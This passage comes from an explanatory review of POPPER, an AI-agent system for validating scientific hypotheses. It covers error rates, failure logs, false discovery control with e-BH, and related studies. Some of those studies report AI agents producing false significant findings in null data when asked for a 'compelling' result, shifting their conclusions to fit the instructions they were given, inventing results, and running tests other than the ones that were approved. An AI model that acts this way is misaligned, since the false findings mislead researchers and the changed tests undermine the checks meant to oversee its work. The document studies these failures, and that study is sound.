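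Three of the paper's authors also rated 90 proposed tests themselves to evaluate the checker. Their ratings correlated moderately with the checker's (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The checker was somewhat more lenient, rating about 85% of the proposals strongly relevant, compared with 77% for the authors. But the authors used the checker's scoring guide, which does not cover whether the main null implies the sub-null, so their agreement is little evidence that the checker enforces that condition.

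### How much depends on the language model

Huang and colleagues also ran POPPER with five language models, all from 2024.

| Model | Error, DiscoveryBench | Error, IL-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.230 | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 0.143 | 0.096 | 0.730 | 0.385 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
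| o1 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.654 | 0.336 |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, POPPER validated 84% of the real IL-2 claims and 78% of the null ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The threshold and the theorem were the same as for the other models, but Haiku's tests violated the theorem's conditions far more often.

The o1 model had the lowest error rates but missed two-thirds of the real IL-2 effects. Huang and colleagues write that GPT-4o "maintained reasonable error control", but its error rate of 0.143 ± 0.039 on DiscoveryBench narrowly fails their own rule for error control.

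These models are now far out of date, so the table is a poor guide to how POPPER would perform with current ones. More recent evidence comes from experiments on other agents. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 425 tasks that resemble the work of POPPER's execution agent. An agent receives a scientific question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, calculates a p-value and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, made the right decision on 93% of the easier tasks and 58% of the harder ones. It also got close to the reference p-value on only 65% and 31%, respectively. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some of those mismatches may reflect defensible alternative methods. Still, POPPER uses the p-value itself to update its running total of evidence, so a p-value that is much too small would inflate that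 total even when the decision is correct.

Newer models can also report false findings when nothing restricts their search. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, at a threshold where honest testing would give 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Unlike POPPER's design agent, these agents were allowed to look through the data before choosing what to test. The result suggests such restrictions will remain necessary even as models improve.

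### The comparison with scientists

Huang and colleagues recruited 11 computational biologists and bioinformaticians, of whom nine completed the study. Six of the nine had or were pursuing a PhD, two were postdoctoral researchers and one had a master's degree. Their experience varied:

- **Genetic data analysis:** six called themselves experts, one intermediate and two beginners.
- **Statistical hypothesis testing:** five called themselves experts, two intermediate and two beginners.
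- **Laboratory work:** three had done biology experiments in a laboratory, and six never had.

The researchers drew 18 tasks from the IL-2 claims, nine null and nine positive, and randomly assigned two to each participant. Participants could receive two positive tasks, two null tasks or one of each, so they could not infer the second answer from the first. Each participant worked in a coding notebook with the same databases as POPPER, tested the claim at α = 0.1, and ran a timer from start to finish.

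Participants could use the internet and language models for help with code, statistics and general biology. They could not look up the specific claim and had to base their answer on the supplied data alone. These rules make the comparison with POPPER more direct, but they also keep scientists from using much of what they normally rely on, such as the literature on a gene. In the conference version, Huang and colleagues call the study "a simplified imitation of real-world research scenarios".

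POPPER finished 9.7 times faster than the participants, wrote 3.6 times as many lines of code and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. POPPER and the participants chose many of the same kinds of test, such as correlations in gene activity. The difference in speed is large and probably real for tasks of this kind, but more code and more tests are not improvements in themselves.

The accuracy results are much less certain. POPPER and the scientists each had a power of 66.7%, or six of the nine real claims. Their false-positive rates were 11.1% and 22.2%, which is one mistake against two among nine null claims, a difference of a single task. The exact 95% intervals are very wide:

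| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 real claims validated | 66.7% | 30% to 93% |
| 1 of 9 null claims validated | 11.1% | 0.3% to 48% |
| 2 of 9 null claims validated | 22.2% | 3% to 60% |

Huang and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between POPPER and human scientists "given the small sample size", and conclude in their abstract that the two performed comparably. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* later repeated this conclusion without mentioning the sample size.

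But a study this small could hardly have found a difference. If the scientists had validated all nine real claims and POPPER only six, a standard exact test would have given a p-value of 0.21, which is not significant. To show that two methods are equally accurate, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. For an 80% chance of showing that two methods with a power of about 67% are within ten percentage points of each other, they would need roughly 380 real claims per method. With nine, the results are compatible with POPPER being much better or much worse than these scientists.

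## Does POPPER make scientific claims by AI agents reliable?

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang and colleagues argue that controlling Type-I errors filters out hypotheses that a language model has hallucinated or that lack support. They add that automation would give small laboratories access to rigorous testing. The first claim depends on whether the limit on false positives holds in practice and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

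### How runs go wrong

To find out why POPPER reached wrong verdicts, Huang and colleagues collected 128 logs of failures from all three sets of claims. They had already drawn up ten categories of failure after reading 20 such logs. They gave OpenAI's o1 each log, the agent's verdict and the correct verdict, and o1 assigned the log to one or more categories. The researchers checked o1's labels on 30 logs by hand and agreed with 93% of them.

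| Type of failure | Share of the 128 failures |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted p-value | 35.9% |
| Ineffective test | 28.1% |
| Test that breaks the implication | 17.2% |
| Incorrect implementation of the test | 8.6% |
| Failure to find the relevant data | 7.0% |
| Hallucination | 0.8% (one case) |
| P-hacking | none |

"Misinterpreted p-value" includes accepting an invalid p-value and ignoring a test's assumptions, as well as misreading a number, so many of these failures probably violate the condition that each e-value be valid. Tests that break the implication violate the condition that the main null imply the sub-null. An ineffective test is less dangerous because it usually misses a real effect. Huang and colleagues do not separate false positives from missed effects, so the percentages do not show which mistakes cause false positives.

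The low figures for hallucination and p-hacking are encouraging, but they come from a sample of only wrong verdicts. The sample therefore excludes runs like the LCP2 one, in which the agent named its group of immune tissues after seeing them ranked but reached a correct verdict. It is also hard to tell from a log whether an agent would have chosen a different test if the data had looked different.

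The RAB39A false positive, in which the execution agent turned a score into a tiny p-value, began in the third round, when that agent ran a different test from the one the design agent had proposed. The proposal was to test whether genetic variants near RAB39A are linked to immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants linked to RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce IL-2. The score was for the link between those variants and RAB39A's activity, which is not evidence that RAB39A controls IL-2.

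The relevance checker could not have caught this mistake, because it scores a proposal before the execution agent writes any code, and the proposal was reasonable. No later step compares the test the agent ran with the one the checker approved.

The e-value formula also makes such mistakes serious. With κ = 0.5, an error that produces a p-value of 1 only halves the running total, so POPPER can recover from it, as it did in the LCP2 run after the agent wrongly concluded that the genes were missing from the data. An error that produces a p-value of 0.0001 multiplies the total by 50, which is enough to validate a claim even after two earlier rounds found no evidence for it, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 12.5.

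The checker is also an imperfect judge of proposals, since its scores agreed only moderately with those of the paper's authors. The authors agreed closely with each other only after discussing 20 proposals, when their agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The checker works only from the written scoring guide.

### Why most validated hypotheses could be false

The limit α applies to each null hypothesis separately. It does not limit the share of validated hypotheses that are false, because that share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were false.

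Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 hypotheses and the null is true for 900 of them. A user runs POPPER on all of them at α = 0.1, and its power is 0.58, as on the IL-2 claims. If the error rate is right at the limit, the expected results are:

- **False claims validated:** 900 × 0.1 = 90.
- **True claims validated:** 100 × 0.58 = 58.

So 90 of the 148 validated claims, or 61%, are false. POPPER has stayed within its error limit and has been useful, raising the share of true claims from 10% to 39%. But a laboratory that followed up all 148 would spend most of its effort on false claims.

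The result depends heavily on the share of hypotheses for which the null is true. If that share were only half, about 15% of the validated claims would be false, and if it were 99%, about 94% would be. To keep the false share of validated claims at 10% or less with the same α and power, the null could be true for no more than 39% of the hypotheses. A share that low seems optimistic for ideas that a language model produces in bulk.

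Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the extreme case. If every hypothesis given to POPPER is null, every hypothesis it validates is false, however well it controls its error rate.

### Bonferroni and e-BH

The paper suggests two remedies but tests neither. One is the Bonferroni correction, which runs POPPER on each of M hypotheses at a stricter limit, α/M. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false claim at or below α. With 1,000 hypotheses and α = 0.1, the running total would have to reach 10,000 instead of 10. In a run of five equally strong tests, each would need a p-value of about 0.006 instead of about 0.099.

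The other remedy controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among those accepted. It uses the e-BH procedure, a version of the widely used Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values:

1. Sort the M final totals from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th total is at least M/(kα).
3. Accept the hypotheses with the k largest totals.

With 1,000 hypotheses and α = 0.1, accepting ten requires each of the ten to have a total of at least 1,000. Accepting 100 requires each of the 100 to have a total of at least 100.

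If the procedure accepts k hypotheses, each false one makes up 1/k of the list. Its total, e, is at least M/(kα), so 1/k is at most αe/M. The false share is therefore at most α/M times the sum of the totals for all the true nulls. There are at most M true nulls, and each one's total averages at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. This proof does not require the hypotheses to be independent, which would suit POPPER because it tests many claims on the same tables.

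POPPER already produces a total for each hypothesis, but it would have to stop later. It currently stops once the total reaches 10, and the successful runs described earlier ended with totals between about 21 and 31. For e-BH to accept all 148 claims in the example, each would need a total of about 68.

The procedure also needs totals that average at most 1 under the null, and POPPER's may not. POPPER validated about 8% of the null IL-2 claims. If those runs ended at totals of about 20, they alone would bring the average to 1.6.

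Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied e-BH to a related problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They used AI agents to look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as an image generator drawing cats of a certain colour unusually often. They then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Five methods that relied on the agent's own judgement had false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

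The researchers next set aside half of each method's queries for statistical tests, converted the p-values to e-values with POPPER's formula, and applied e-BH with a target false discovery rate of 0.1. The rates fell to around the target, although one method still had a rate of 0.29 on a task about images of right-handed people. True discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Some of that loss may occur because e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses to be set in advance, and setting it too high makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues developed a method called DISCO that uses the number actually tested. In exchange, it restricts what the agent can see of the results when it picks the next hypothesis, and it stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its total reaches 50. On text tasks, DISCO averaged 7.1 true discoveries, compared with 4.4 for a similar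 method with a preset maximum. On image tasks, the averages were 6.9 and 4.1. DISCO's measured false discovery rate averaged 1% or less on both types of task.

Madras and colleagues tried a rule like POPPER's, though they did not test POPPER itself. The rule accepts a hypothesis once its total evidence passes 1/α. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the rule's false discovery rate exceeded the target. With real AI models, the measured rate was about 1%. A limit on Type-I errors can therefore work well in practice when the proposed hypotheses are good and the tests are sound, but it does not guarantee a low false discovery rate. Madras and colleagues also had an easier task than POPPER, because they tested each pattern directly, without sub-hypotheses, and could get new data by querying the model again.

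The e-BH procedure can be applied only once all the totals are available, but an AI research system may produce hypotheses continuously. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) used LORD, which tests hypotheses as they arrive. Each test uses up part of the error limit, and each discovery restores some of it. In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 5%, the actual rate stayed near 1%, while testing every hypothesis at a fixed 0.05 threshold gave a rate of 41%.

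Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the validation data from the file system while the agent's code runs. A similar barrier could enforce POPPER's rule that agents must not look at unused data. But, as Sargsyan points out, it would not stop a model from getting a public dataset some other way.

### Is reanalysing stored data enough?

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Dionizije Fa and Marko Culjak praise POPPER for having agents test claims instead of building a case for them. But they object that its "experiments" are analyses of existing databases. They contrast this with software, where an agent can run a program, see it fail and discard it, so each attempt rules something out. They argue that in biology only new experiments and replications do that reliably, while another analysis of the same data mostly adds another plausible explanation.

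They illustrate the problem with two agents and one dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey for 2017–2018. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. Their results, in points on a depression questionnaire for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, were:

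| Instruction | Estimated change | 95% interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no correlation | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe the conclusions as conflicting. The second interval is wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. The example is still a problem for POPPER, which relies on p-values. With κ = 0.5, the first p-value gives an e-value of 20.4, enough to validate a claim at α = 0.1 with one test, while the second gives 0.54. The verdict could therefore depend on which defensible analysis the execution agent chose.

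Fa and Culjak also cite the RAB39A case, but it supports their objection less well. In that case, the agent ran the wrong test and misread the result, and it could make the same mistakes with data from a new experiment.

Huang and colleagues had already written that POPPER can work with any source of valid p-values. An execution agent could control laboratory robots or ask technicians to carry out a protocol. Fa and Culjak accept this in principle but note that nobody has yet deployed such a version.

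New measurements would make the condition on sequential information easier to meet, but they would help with the implication condition only if they came from an experiment that intervened on the supposed cause. Measuring ZAP70 and IL-2 in another thousand tissue samples would give one more correlation. Switching ZAP70 off in T cells and measuring IL-2 would test regulation much more directly. The CRISPR screens behind the IL-2 benchmark were experiments of this kind, so Huang and colleagues scored POPPER against answers from a stronger method than any it could use.

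### How agents choose an analysis

Even with new data, an agent has to decide how to analyse them. Four studies from 2026 examined such decisions. None tested POPPER, but they are relevant to its need for valid p-values and its separation of the agents from the final verdict.

Frontier models often choose a test that does not suit the data. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao and colleagues describe a task from their benchmark, P-Bench, which was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the tumour's purity. A few extreme values made the association look highly significant in a linear regression. GPT-5.4 identified these values but still used linear regression and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant association.

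Miao and colleagues then trained a small model, Fisher-R1, on simulated tasks, with 90% of its reward depending on the accuracy of the p-value. On the harder tasks it got both the decision and the p-value right 33% of the time, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.4. Such training might help POPPER's execution agent, but at that accuracy most of its p-values on hard problems would still be unreliable.

Instructions can also change an agent's conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, with one hypothesis for each. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis endorsed it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for problems such as invented results, which narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Merely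 calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs alone had larger effects when agents had more room to explore. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round but then diverged, and the agents' choices of which model to report widened the gap. On the immigration question, a smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

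These two studies are relevant to the requirement that POPPER's agents choose a test before they see the data. POPPER is partly protected because its design agent cannot fit 100 models and choose the one it prefers, and every completed test counts towards the total. But the execution agent can explore the data within each test, and the design agent is told in its prompt that a good test "should serve as a strong evidence for the main hypothesis".

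Another AI reviewer might not help much, because selective analyses can look sound when each is read on its own. In the study of opposing beliefs, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts rated a sample of 40 reports, and most of them found no major error in 78% of that sample.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou therefore propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. To estimate it for the immigration question, they had agents generate 4,392 analyses for about $100. POPPER could report an m-value for each test. A low m-value would not prove that an analysis was wrong, because if most agents overlook the same confounding factor, the one analysis that adjusts for it will look extreme.

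Agents may also declare findings too readily. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average does. In 110 samples with no predictable pattern, the agents said yes 16% to 44% of the time, while a conventional regression test gave false positives in 8%.

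Liu then told three of the agents to say yes only if the result was significant at the 5% level after correcting for every model they had tried. Their false positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed more real patterns. Claude Opus 5.5's detection of a weak pattern fell from 74% of samples to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

Liu suggests that researchers let the agent develop a forecast, then apply a fixed rule themselves, using data the agent has not seen. POPPER already follows part of this advice, because ordinary code, not a language model, compares the running total with 1/α. But its execution agent calculates each p-value from data it has been free to inspect. When Liu applied a fixed test to withheld data, false positives stayed at or below 5%, but the test detected the weak pattern in only 25% to 28% of samples. POPPER would probably lose power too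 if it held back part of each table for the final test.
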